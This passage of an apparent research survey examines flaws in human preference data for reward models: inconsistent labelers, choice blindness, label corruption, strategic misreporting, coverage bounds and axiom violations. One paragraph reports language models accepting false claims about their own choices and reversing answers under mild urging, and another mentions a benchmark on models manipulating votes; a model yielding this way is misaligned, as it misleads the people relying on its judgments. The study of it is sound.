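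The link between strictness and consistency may come partly from the scale. A labeler who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict labelers will tend to look reliable. Whatever the cause, filtering such data for consistency also produces a stricter panel, and consistency alone doesn't make the stricter view correct. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance.

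### Choices that people do not recognise

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people know what they chose. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked each to compare 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the 20 choices, a page displayed one response as the participant's selection and asked them to justify it. In four of those ten cases, the page displayed the response the participant had rejected.

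Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. In their written justifications, some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps.

The experiment is good evidence that people remember their choices between unfamiliar texts poorly, or have little attachment to them. It provides little evidence about whether the recorded answers were unstable, because each swap came after the participant had chosen, and ordinary data collection includes no swaps. To find out whether participants would choose differently a second time, a researcher would have to present the same pair again. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without saying so. Wu counted a swap as detected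 only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen, and 40% of participants showed some form of awareness during or after the task.

Wu also reports that participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, and connects this to the possibility that many labels are unstable. But people with stable preferences can also disagree this often. If everyone prefers the same response in each pair but picks it only 67% of the time, two people will agree in 56% of cases.

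#### How much damage wrong labels do

In a second experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Wu then measured how much more reward the models gave the preferred response than the rejected one, on average, in test data. This gap halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for a model with 2 billion. Accuracy changed little at first, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed.

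The Bradley-Terry model explains much of this pattern. If a share s of labels is reversed at random, a response that won a share p of its comparisons now wins s + (1 − 2s)p. Small leads in reward are multiplied by about 1 − 2s, so they halve when s is 25%, and large leads shrink proportionally more. But the same formula applies to every Borda count, so the ranking of responses stays the same as long as s is below one half and comparisons are plentiful. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, so it changes little. When developers tune the policy, halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy moves less but in the same direction.

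Errors concentrated on certain pairs can change the ranking. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest leads produced disagreement on 23%. The first case looks more realistic because people probably make the most errors on close pairs. But it is still extreme, because Wu reversed all of those labels, while someone unsure about close pairs would get about half of them wrong.

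Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, according to the uncorrupted reward model, as one would expect from labels that carry no information. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, so to a developer who watched only those scores, the responses would have seemed to be improving.

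### Disagreement that reflects real values

Much of the apparent noise in preference data may be real variation in preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which concerns ways to assess and pay labelers, notes that preference data usually have no true label because labelers may legitimately prefer different things. Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept this, agreeing that picking one response in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference worth learning from. They also describe a problem that repeated questions cannot detect, because labelers can each answer consistently while interpreting the question differently. For example, one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

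Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for cases where several responses are acceptable. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence can be given as 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for the formation of Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each prompt, and each person could accept any number of its three responses. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. A method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others, which Chua and colleagues call preference-validity compression.

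The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, a response would get at least two of three votes 72% of the time. Two or more responses would then reach that threshold for 80% of prompts, which is almost identical to the observed figure. The 79% therefore reflects participants' general willingness to accept responses and is not evidence that they agreed about particular ones, though this does not mean that they answered at random. Their written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, two people also accepted a less popular response because it weighed moral principle against career obligations.

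Chua and colleagues did not repeat prompts to test stability, but their data suggest why answers might change. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to a prompt. If forced to pick one, many of these participants would have been choosing between responses they found acceptable. Their choice could easily change on another day without any change in their values, and they would lose little whichever response was selected. A reversal on the reactor prompts is much harder to explain this way.

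### Whether people misreport to steer a model

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport their preferences to promote narratives they favour, but don't claim to have observed this. No published study appears to show paid labelers or chatbot users doing so. The lack of such studies is weak evidence of honesty, because the standard datasets could not reveal this behaviour even if it were common. Deliberate attacks that plant false feedback are a separate security problem.

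Labelers may also have little motive to answer strategically. Tactical voters in elections usually know how votes turn into seats, and polls give them some idea of what others will do. A contractor who compares chatbot responses typically has neither kind of information and is only one of many labelers. The most relevant experiments therefore come from settings where people know that a system is learning from them and have some reason to care.

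In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and ran a randomised experiment with 750 people. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the others understood that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about musical tastes but would not recommend anything. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The researchers controlled which songs the player offered. People who read that the algorithm relied on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied on listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure.

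Most of this behaviour need not be dishonest. Someone who learns that the like button matters and presses it more often for songs they enjoy is communicating more clearly. Cen and colleagues describe such users as trying to help the algorithm learn their preferences. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said that they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of it, which is closer to misreporting in the sense of the theorems. But these users were shaping their own recommendations, whereas a labeler's answers are pooled with other people's, so each labeler has far less influence over the result and shares it with everyone.

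People will also give up money to influence what an AI system learns. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and splits of $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Participants who believed their decisions would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though they gave up money by doing so. They kept doing this after learning that the training had stopped.

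These participants are a poor fit for the theory's dishonest labeler, who misreports to get a policy that serves their own reward. They changed their answers because they cared about what the system would learn. One could call the new answers less truthful, since they differ from how the same people would otherwise play, or more truthful, since they express a view about how an AI ought to behave. The same ambiguity arises when a developer asks which response is "better". A labeler might pick the response they would enjoy receiving or the one they think a chatbot should give to the public, and the two choices may require different reward functions.

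Paid labelers also want to keep their jobs, a motive the incentive theorems leave out. When OpenAI's researchers built InstructGPT, they tended to reject labelers who agreed with them too rarely, so applicants had a reason to guess what the researchers wanted. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found a comparable effect in selection decisions. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical because they believed that AI valued analytical traits. A labeler who does something similar is misreporting to pass the screening and has no interest in the final policy, so a rule that removes the gain from steering the policy does nothing to prevent it.

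### Simulated voters

Language models could in principle stand in for labelers in a test of incentives, because researchers can assign them preferences and run thousands of elections cheaply. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under five voting rules that include Borda and Copeland. The model receives a preference ranking, the other four ballots and the voting rule, and then votes. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether any would have elected an option the voter prefers to the one an honest ballot would elect. Depending on the version, the prompt asks the model to vote sincerely, asks it to get the best outcome it can, reminds it that honest voting matters, or tells it that it is an expert in voting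 theory.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published a benchmark design and some baselines, but no results for language models. In elections where a voter can gain by lying, a random ballot improves the outcome for that voter 22% of the time. Under Borda, the rule that pooled fitting follows, it does so 12.8% of the time, the lowest rate of the five voting rules. A voter who often manipulates Borda successfully is therefore unlikely to be doing so by chance. The designers chose the elections so that a voter could gain by lying in half of them, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often such opportunities arise.

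Some evidence comes from simpler simulated voters. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to exploit, while instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round, was comparatively hard.

Even good results from language models would be difficult to apply to people. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two responses, then told them in a neutral tone that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Wu also ran a version on thirteen models that stated their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, and the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. Newer models may behave differently. But if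 a mild suggestion can reverse a simulated voter's preference, whether the voter answers honestly may depend mainly on how the experimenter phrased the prompt.

### Why the answers alone cannot settle it

This kind of misreporting can't be detected in an ordinary dataset, however large, because the dataset contains only answers, and a strategic labeler produces the same distribution of answers as an honest labeler with a different reward function.

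Carelessness creates a similar problem. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study chatbot users who occasionally see two responses and pick one, with no reward for doing it carefully. In their model, a user picks the first response with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the chance that an attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. An attentive user with a mild preference (μ = 0.6, η = 1) picks the first response 60% of the time. So does a user who would always prefer it when paying attention but mostly clicks at random (μ = 1, η = 0.2).

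To detect inattentive users, Cai and Li propose drawing the two responses from different language models, one stronger than the other. Developers then treat users who rarely favour the stronger model as inattentive and drop their answers. This works if everyone would favour the stronger model equally often when paying attention. If some attentive users prefer the weaker model's style, the method wrongly classifies them as inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when the assumption fails, but either remedy requires a way to tell which users share tastes.

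The table compares four labelers who each pick response a over b 60% of the time, assuming they don't remember their earlier answers.

| Labeler | Same answer minutes later | Same answer weeks later | Picks the better response in a clear-cut pair | If the answers stop affecting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with a mild preference | 52% | 52% | Nearly always | No change |
| Careless, with a strong preference | 52% | 52% | 60% | No change |
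| Certain on any given day, but prefers a on only 60% of days | 100% | 52% | Nearly always | No change |
| Strategic, answering from a false reward | 52% | 52% | Nearly always, unless a lie pays | Answers move towards the true reward |

Researchers can detect unstable preferences by showing labelers the same pair of responses again, soon afterward for some pairs and weeks later for others. They can detect carelessness by including pairs in which one response is clearly better. To identify strategic answers, they have to change the incentives or know the labeler's true preferences from another source.

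### An experiment with assigned payoffs

Researchers can know participants' true preferences by assigning them. Experimental economists often do this by attaching a cash value to each outcome. A participant would see three chatbot responses with a payoff printed next to each, compare them in pairs, and receive the payoff of whichever response the aggregation rule selected. A participant who picked the lower-paying response in a pair would then be either making a mistake or lying.

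The three-labeler example from earlier is a suitable game for testing whether labelers answer truthfully. The first two labelers earn $3 if a wins, $2 if b wins and nothing if c wins. The third earns $3 for b, $2 for c and nothing for a. Under pooled fitting, honest answers leave a and b tied, and the first labeler can break the tie in a's favor by picking c over b. If a coin toss settles ties, this lie raises the labeler's expected pay from $2.50 to $3. The lie is easy to recognise because b pays the labeler $2 more than c.

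Under the median rule, the researchers would instead fit scores for each labeler separately, with a small penalty to keep them finite, and take the median score of each response. Two of the three labelers rank a first, so a wins and those two get $3 each. The third labeler would like to prevent this but cannot, because the two who agree determine the median. Each labeler compares three pairs, which allows eight possible sets of answers. If the other two labelers are honest, none of these sets earns a labeler more than answering honestly. The general guarantee for the median rule doesn't apply here because the responses do not fill a box, so the researchers would have to check every payoff table in this way before using it.

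Computer players who always answer honestly could take two of the three places. Participants would know this, so they would not have to guess what other people might do, and one participant's behaviour would not affect another's. The researchers would randomise three things:

- whether pooled fitting or the median rule selects the response;
- whether participants get an explanation of the rule, with practice rounds in which they can change their answers and watch the winner change;
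- whether pay depends on the selected response or is a flat $2.75.

This gives eight groups. Under pooled fitting, two groups receive the explanation, one with a stake and one with flat pay, and comparing them isolates the effect of the stake. Without the flat-pay group, a rise in misreporting after the explanation might only mean that participants took the practice rounds as a hint that they were supposed to lie.

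Some games should be designed so that no labeler can gain by lying under either rule, for example by giving all three the same payoffs. How often labelers choose the lower-paying response in those games measures carelessness. Assigned payoffs cannot measure whether people's own tastes are stable, so participants would also compare ordinary responses with no payoffs attached. They would see some of these pairs again at the end of the session and others two weeks later. If their answers come from a fixed reward, they should repeat their original choices about equally often after both intervals, apart from the effect of memory. A much lower rate after two weeks would mean that their preferences had changed.

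#### How many people it needs

Suppose that 10% of participants pick the lower-paying response when they have no stake, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people per group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05²,

or about 680. Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, 0.84 to the 80% power, and the second bracket adds up the variances of the two groups. Eight groups of this size would require nearly 5,500 people.

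Testing whether the median rule removes the temptation to misreport requires more people. If the stake raises misreporting from 10% to 15% under pooled fitting but leaves it at 10% under the median rule, the researchers have to estimate the difference between those two changes. The sample-size formula then includes four variances, and each of the four groups needs about 1,250 people.

Having each participant play several games would reduce the number of participants needed. If each person plays 20 games and the correlation between one person's games is 0.3, each person provides as much information as three independent answers. The simple comparison would then need about 230 people per group, and the comparison of the two rules about 420. The correlation is a guess and should be estimated in a pilot study. If people either lie habitually or are always honest, extra games add little information.

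#### What the results could mean

If misreporting rises only under pooled fitting, and only when people have a stake and understand the rule, then people respond to incentives much as the theorems assume. If it rises equally under both rules, participants are lying even where it gains them nothing, and strategyproofness would not by itself produce honest data. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues count such lies separately in their benchmark, and a study of people should do the same. If misreporting stays near 10% in every group, most people may answer honestly when lying would gain them only 50 cents. The researchers could then raise the payoffs to find out how large a gain leads more people to lie, or add more computer players to test whether people still lie when their influence is small.

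People may act differently on their convictions than they do for cash. Someone who would not lie for 50 cents might lie to make a chatbot more sympathetic to their politics. A follow-up could therefore use real preferences. Participants would first compare responses on contested subjects with nothing at stake. Some weeks later they would compare the same pairs again, but half would first be told that the group's answers would determine which chatbot they all used for the next month. Any change among those not told would measure ordinary instability, and any additional change among those told would be due to the stake. As with the ultimatum game, some of that additional change might come from people thinking harder about what the chatbot should do, so the researchers would also need to check whether it was largest on the pairs where exaggeration could affect the outcome.

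## Whether the comparisons cover enough

Even honest and consistent answers reveal preferences only about qualities that differ between the responses being compared. If the two responses in every pair are equally polite, a labeler's answers don't show how much they value politeness. A developer could tune the model to be much blunter without any evidence of how the labeler would feel about it. The theorems account for this by multiplying the error bound by a coverage coefficient.

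### Two coefficients

As before, the covariance matrix Σ_i is the average of xxᵀ over labeler i's n comparisons, with x the difference between the two responses' features. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀΣ_i u is the mean squared difference between compared responses in that direction. If a policy π produces responses with average features z_π, its coverage coefficient is

√(z_πᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ z_π).

For a single linear reward, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes a pessimistic method, which scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. The paper proves that this method falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), multiplied by the coverage coefficient of the best policy. The bound does not depend on how well the data cover other policies.

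Pessimism matters here because a rarely compared response can look good by luck. Suppose response b is truly worth 1 less than a, and b is compared only once, with a. It has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the fit ranks b above a, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward produces b. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, however many comparisons of other responses the developer adds. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the ordinary method loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks like 1/√n. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor.

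The incentive bound for the median rule uses κ_i, the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. To prove the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues compare honest answers with an ideal case in which labeler i reveals their exact weights. Labeler i cannot do better than this ideal by lying, so the gain from lying is at most what honest answers lose relative to it. That loss depends on how well the data cover the policy that the exact weights would produce. But this policy also depends on the other labelers' answers, and strategyproofness must hold whatever those answers are, so the proof allows for every policy.

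Both coefficients depend on the choice of zero point for the features. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so the comparisons have no variation in that direction and the coefficient can be arbitrarily large, even though that feature cannot affect anyone's choice. Subtracting a reference vector, such as the second response's features, reduces the coefficient to at most 1 without changing the ranking of policies. The definition of κ_i has no reference vector, so a careless choice of features can make coverage look much worse than it is.

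### An example with two features

Suppose a policy can set each of two features anywhere between −1 and 1. If Σ is the identity matrix, compared responses typically differ by about 1 on each feature and κ is √(1 + 1), or about 1.4. If they typically differ by only 0.1 on the second feature, Σ is diag(1, 0.01) and κ is √(1 + 100), or about 10. If we set the constant to one and drop the logarithmic terms, the bound on the gain from misreporting with 10,000 comparisons is 0.02 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

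A labeler can achieve a gain of this size. One example is a single labeler whose weights are just below (0.0014, 0.14), with no sampling noise, so that the estimate equals the truth. When the comparisons cover the second feature poorly, the confidence set includes (0, 0), so the pessimistic rule sets both features to 0, as in the earlier one-feature example. If the labeler exaggerates both weights, the rule sets both features to 1, which is worth 0.14 to the labeler. If Σ were the identity matrix, the rule would set the second feature to 1 without any exaggeration, and the labeler could gain only about 0.001.

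The two coefficients are equal in this example because the best policy is at a corner of the square and all four corners are equally well covered. They differ when the features are correlated in the data. Suppose compared responses differ by about 1 on each feature, but the differences have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because thorough responses are also longer. The coefficient is then 1.03 for the corner (1, 1) and 4.5 for (1, −1). If labelers on average like both features, the welfare guarantee depends only on the smaller coefficient. The incentive guarantee depends on the larger one, because some combination of answers could lead to a policy that is thorough but short.

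### How many comparisons a real feature space needs

None of these papers calculates the incentive bound for realistic sizes, so the calculation here is new. It uses d = 768 features, the width of the final layer in some small language models. If each feature can range from −1 to 1 and Σ is the identity matrix, κ is √768, or about 28, and the bound is 768/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each labeler. With weights of length at most 1, the values of a labeler's best and worst policies can differ by at most 2√768, or about 55. The bound falls to a tenth of that range only when n reaches 25d, or 19,200 comparisons, which would take each labeler 320 hours at one minute per comparison.

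This figure is for a labeler who cares equally about all 768 features. The range is 2 for a labeler who cares about only one feature, and the bound reaches a tenth of that range only at 25d² comparisons, or nearly 15 million.

If the developers always compared responses from opposite corners of the box, the mean squared difference on each feature would reach its maximum of 4, which would halve κ and reduce the requirement to 4,800. But setting the constant to one was optimistic. By standard large-sample theory, the typical error of a Bradley-Terry fit is at least 2√(d/n), which multiplies the requirement by four and brings it back to 19,200. The constant in the proof is far larger, at roughly a trillion for a largest possible reward of about 28.

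Public datasets are much too small for this. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, enough for about eight labelers at 19,200 each. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations from about 1,500 people, or a few conversations and tens of comparisons per person. With 50 comparisons per labeler, the condition n ≥ 25d allows at most two features.

Σ_i has no inverse when there are fewer comparisons than features. Fifty comparisons in 768 dimensions, for example, leave at least 718 directions with no information about the labeler's preferences. The usual fix is to add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to Σ_i. This also adds λB² inside the square root of the error term, where B is the maximum length of the weight vector, so the error term is at least B√λ. If a policy moves a distance |z| in an unexplored direction, its coverage coefficient is |z|/√λ, and the product of the two is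 at least B|z| for any λ. Such a policy could be worth at most B|z| to anyone, so the bound is finite but uninformative.

### What existing data can reveal

Researchers can measure coverage in an existing dataset without collecting new labels. They need the text of the compared responses, a record of who judged each pair, and a frozen network to turn responses into features. From these they can compute Σ_i for each labeler and its eigenvalues, which give the amount of variation in each independent direction. A few large eigenvalues followed by hundreds near zero would mean that the labeler's comparisons covered only a small part of the feature space.

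Computing κ_i exactly is hard because it requires a search over all policies, but researchers can find upper and lower bounds. For the upper bound, they can take the highest value of √(φᵀΣ_i⁻¹φ) among the available responses to each prompt and average these values over prompts. This bound holds for policies that choose among the available responses. The coefficient of any particular policy, such as one that always gives the longest response, is a lower bound.

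Researchers can also test whether a smaller set of features would help by keeping only the few directions in which compared responses vary most and recomputing the bound. This will nearly always make coverage look better, because it discards the directions the comparisons covered least. The improvement is real only if the tuned policy cannot move in the discarded directions and labelers do not care about them. Held-out comparisons can partly check the second condition. If predictions for a labeler get worse after the reduction, the discarded directions mattered to that person.

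Existing data can't be used to measure how well the comparisons cover responses that only the tuned model would produce. Once a developer has trained the model, they can easily measure coverage for that one policy, because computing the features of its responses requires no labels. But κ_i concerns every policy that some set of answers could have led to, and the dataset contains responses from none of them. The gap also affects training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) examines direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If the comparisons lack high-reward responses, the DPO objective contains no explicit signal to make those responses more likely, however well the developers minimise the loss.

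Comparisons that include every response are not always enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a case with three responses, unlimited comparisons of every pair and perfect optimisation. DPO can learn the desired preference, the opposite one or none, depending on how often each pair appears. When a model cannot match all the comparisons at once, fitting it gives more weight to the pairs that appear more often. The coverage coefficients do not account for this problem, because the theorems that use them assume that the linear reward is correct.

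### Collecting better comparisons

Developers can improve coverage by choosing pairs deliberately. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose feature difference the existing data cover worst.

Another approach is to collect new comparisons from the model as it improves. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that works in rounds. In each round the current model generates pairs of responses, a feedback source labels them, and the developers update the model. If the first batch is large enough, the updated model is closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better and the next batch is more informative.

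To reach an error of ε, a method that samples only from the starting model needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C measures how poorly the starting model covers the target. The round-by-round method needs about the larger of C · ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R limits how far the target's weights can be from the starting model's. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first method needs 1,000,000 comparisons and the second about 39,000. Kim and colleagues also report experiments on practical alignment tasks in which the round-by-round method did better than training on fixed data and improved steadily from round to round. These results agree with their theory but don't prove that coverage was the cause.

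This saving may weaken labelers' incentive to answer truthfully. The incentive theorem assumes that the developers fix each labeler's pairs in advance, so that answers cannot affect κ_i. If the model generates new pairs after each round, a labeler who lies in the first round can influence which pairs everyone sees in the second. Kim and colleagues analyse feedback that exactly follows a single reward, so no labeler lies in their setting.

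Kim and colleagues also propose an alternative that takes some of its pairs from a G-optimal design, a classical statistical method for choosing observations to make the worst prediction error as small as possible. The design depends only on features, so developers can compute it before collecting any answers. Used alone, it would fit the incentive theorem better, but half the comparisons in their algorithm still come from the current model, so the incentive problem would remain for that half. In ordinary regression, the best design lowers the largest value of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ to d, which corresponds to a κ of √d. For comparisons across many prompts, Kim and colleagues guarantee only d², and they leave open whether a better design exists. Good design can therefore remove the penalty for neglected directions, but κ would still grow with the number of features.

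### One comparison from each of many people

If a developer needs only the average preference, asking many people can make up for having few answers from each. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to estimate the population's average weights. In its model, everyone's weight vector has length 1, people answer without error, and the developers draw the direction q of each feature difference uniformly at random. If q is replaced with zero whenever a person prefers the second response, the average over all directions points exactly along that person's weights. This average has the same length for everyone, about 1/√(2πd), so averaging over people and dividing by this length gives the average weights.

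To estimate average welfare with an error of ε, the method needs about d/ε² people, where d is the number of features. An error within a tenth of the largest possible range, as in the calculation above, means ε is 0.2. With 768 features and the constant again set to one, the method needs 19,200 people, each making one comparison. The incentive bound for the median rule required 19,200 comparisons from every labeler, or 768,000 from a panel of 40. Working out the variance of the estimator raises the number of people needed to about 60,000, which is still within the size of existing datasets. With that many people, one false answer moves the estimated average by about 0.001, so it changes the outcome only when two responses are nearly tied.

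One comparison per person is not enough to learn how much people disagree. If half the population has weights θ and the other half −θ, every comparison splits the population 50 to 50, whatever θ is. A response that pleases half the people and upsets the rest then looks the same as one to which everybody is indifferent. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, or one in which people also indicate whether their preference is strong, are enough in principle to recover the whole distribution of weights.

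However, the number of people required can be impractically large. One measure of welfare subtracts the standard deviation of people's utilities from the average. For the same accuracy as before, the guarantee for this measure requires about 69 million people who each make two comparisons, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The median rule would be harder still, because a median depends on more than averages and variances. With two comparisons per person and 768 features, the bound for estimating the third moment, the next statistic in the series, exceeds 10³¹ people. These are upper limits, and a better method might need far fewer people, but a quantity that the data determine in principle may still be impractical to estimate.

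The method also assumes that developers can find a prompt and two responses for every direction in the feature space. Uneven coverage changes how much each group's preferences count. Suppose half the people have weights (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and the feature differences follow a normal distribution with covariance diag(1, 0.01). Averaging the answers as before gives a vector proportional to (1, 0.1), so the second group has a tenth of the influence of the first. Dividing by the covariance overcorrects to (1, 10), which gives the second group ten times the influence of the first. Developers could instead give more weight to comparisons in rarer directions, but a few comparisons would then dominate the result and make it noisier.

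A compromise would be to estimate each labeler's weights mainly from their own answers and fill the gaps with the pattern in the population. Each labeler would then need to make fewer comparisons. But the estimate for one labeler would also depend on what others answered, so the existing incentive guarantee would not apply, because each confidence set in its proof is built from one labeler's answers alone.

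### A test that removes coverage on purpose

Researchers can test whether poor coverage matters as much as the bounds suggest by starting with good coverage and removing it. Measuring gains and losses requires knowing the true weights, so the labelers have to be simulated, although the responses can be real. A natural first version uses the two-feature square, where the theorem's assumptions hold exactly.

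The researchers would vary coverage and the amount of data separately. To change coverage, they would replace pairs that differ a lot on the second feature with pairs that barely differ on it, keeping the number of comparisons and the variation on the first feature the same. To change the amount of data, they would delete a labeler's comparisons at random, which on average leaves Σ_i unchanged. The table gives the predicted limits on the gain from lying, again with the constant set to one and the logarithms dropped.

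| Mean squared difference on the second feature | Comparisons per labeler | κ | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 10,000 | 5.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 10 | 0.28 |

In each condition, researchers would search for the false weights that most benefit one labeler, repeat the simulation with fresh random answers and record the average gain. The simulated labelers should include some with weak preferences on the neglected feature, since the earlier example suggests that they have the most to gain from exaggerating. If the largest gain rises in proportion to κ/√n, researchers can estimate the constant from the results and use it in place of the very large one in the proof. If the gain hardly changes, poor coverage is a smaller practical danger than the bound implies.

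A second version would test whether discouraging lying requires better coverage than limiting welfare loss does. Suppose labelers like both features on average, so the best policy is (1, 1). Removing pairs in which one feature rises while the other falls leaves (1, 1) well covered but makes the corner (1, −1) poorly covered. This loosens the theory's limit on gains from lying, while its limit on welfare loss with honest labelers stays about the same. Removing pairs in which both features rise together should loosen both limits.

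The result of this version also depends on the other simulated labelers. If they all want both features, no single labeler can move the outcome to (1, −1), and poor coverage of that corner may never matter. The researchers should therefore run the test once with honest labelers drawn from a realistic population, and once with the others' answers chosen so that one labeler decides the outcome on the second feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the weaker coverage condition is enough when everyone else is honest. A large gain only in the second run would mean that this condition describes ordinary labeling better than the worst-case one.

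## Whether trained reward models respect unanimity and majorities

Ge and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a fitted reward can contradict every labeler even when the comparisons cover all the responses and contain no errors. They assume that each labeler ranks all the responses in an order that some linear reward could produce, and that the developers fit a single linear reward to all the comparisons together. For some sets of responses and labelers, the fitted reward ranks one response above another although every labeler prefers the second, which violates Pareto optimality. In the same cases, it also contradicts a ranking that most labelers share, which violates pairwise majority consistency.

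The theorem applies to the Bradley-Terry model and to any other method that minimises the sum of ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)) over the comparisons, provided that ℓ is convex, is nondecreasing, and takes some value below ℓ(0). The hinge and exponential losses also meet these conditions.

Violations of unanimity and of majority preference have different causes. A reward that can give each response any score ranks responses by their Borda count, and a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher count. The unanimity failure therefore comes from restricting the rewards. But even an unrestricted fit can overrule the majority, as it does in the colour example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

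Linearity doesn't restrict a reward model when the feature differences between responses are linearly independent, because weights can then be chosen to produce any scores. With 768 features, this is typically true of a handful of responses to one prompt. But the model must use the same weights for every prompt, and at most 768 of the 160,800 feature differences in HH-RLHF's training data can be linearly independent.

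### How a fit can overrule everyone

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reduce the problem to one labeler and three responses in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. With numbers filled in, response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so c is almost identical to b. The labeler's weights are (0.5, 1), which makes a worth 0.5, c worth 0.005 and b worth 0, so the labeler ranks a first, then c, then b. The fitted weights must have length 1. The table gives the Bradley-Terry loss from each comparison for three choices of weights.

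| Fitted weights | a over b | a over c | c over b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.698 | 1.322 |
| (0.71, 0.71), which ties b and c | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.495 |
| (0.45, 0.89), the labeler's own direction | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.691 | 1.681 |

The best weights are almost exactly (1, 0), which put c below b. Because b and c are so close together, the loss from comparing them stays between 0.686 and 0.700 whatever the weights are. Ranking that pair correctly lowers its loss by at most about 0.012 but raises the loss on the other two pairs by at least 0.17. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget. Comparisons with long feature differences, or in directions that come up often, have the most influence on how it is allocated.

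Without the limit, this labeler would not be a problem, because scaling up the labeler's own weights would bring all three losses towards zero. No explicit limit is necessary when labelers disagree. If one person prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, their combined loss grows as the fitted difference between a and b moves away from zero, which keeps the weights small.

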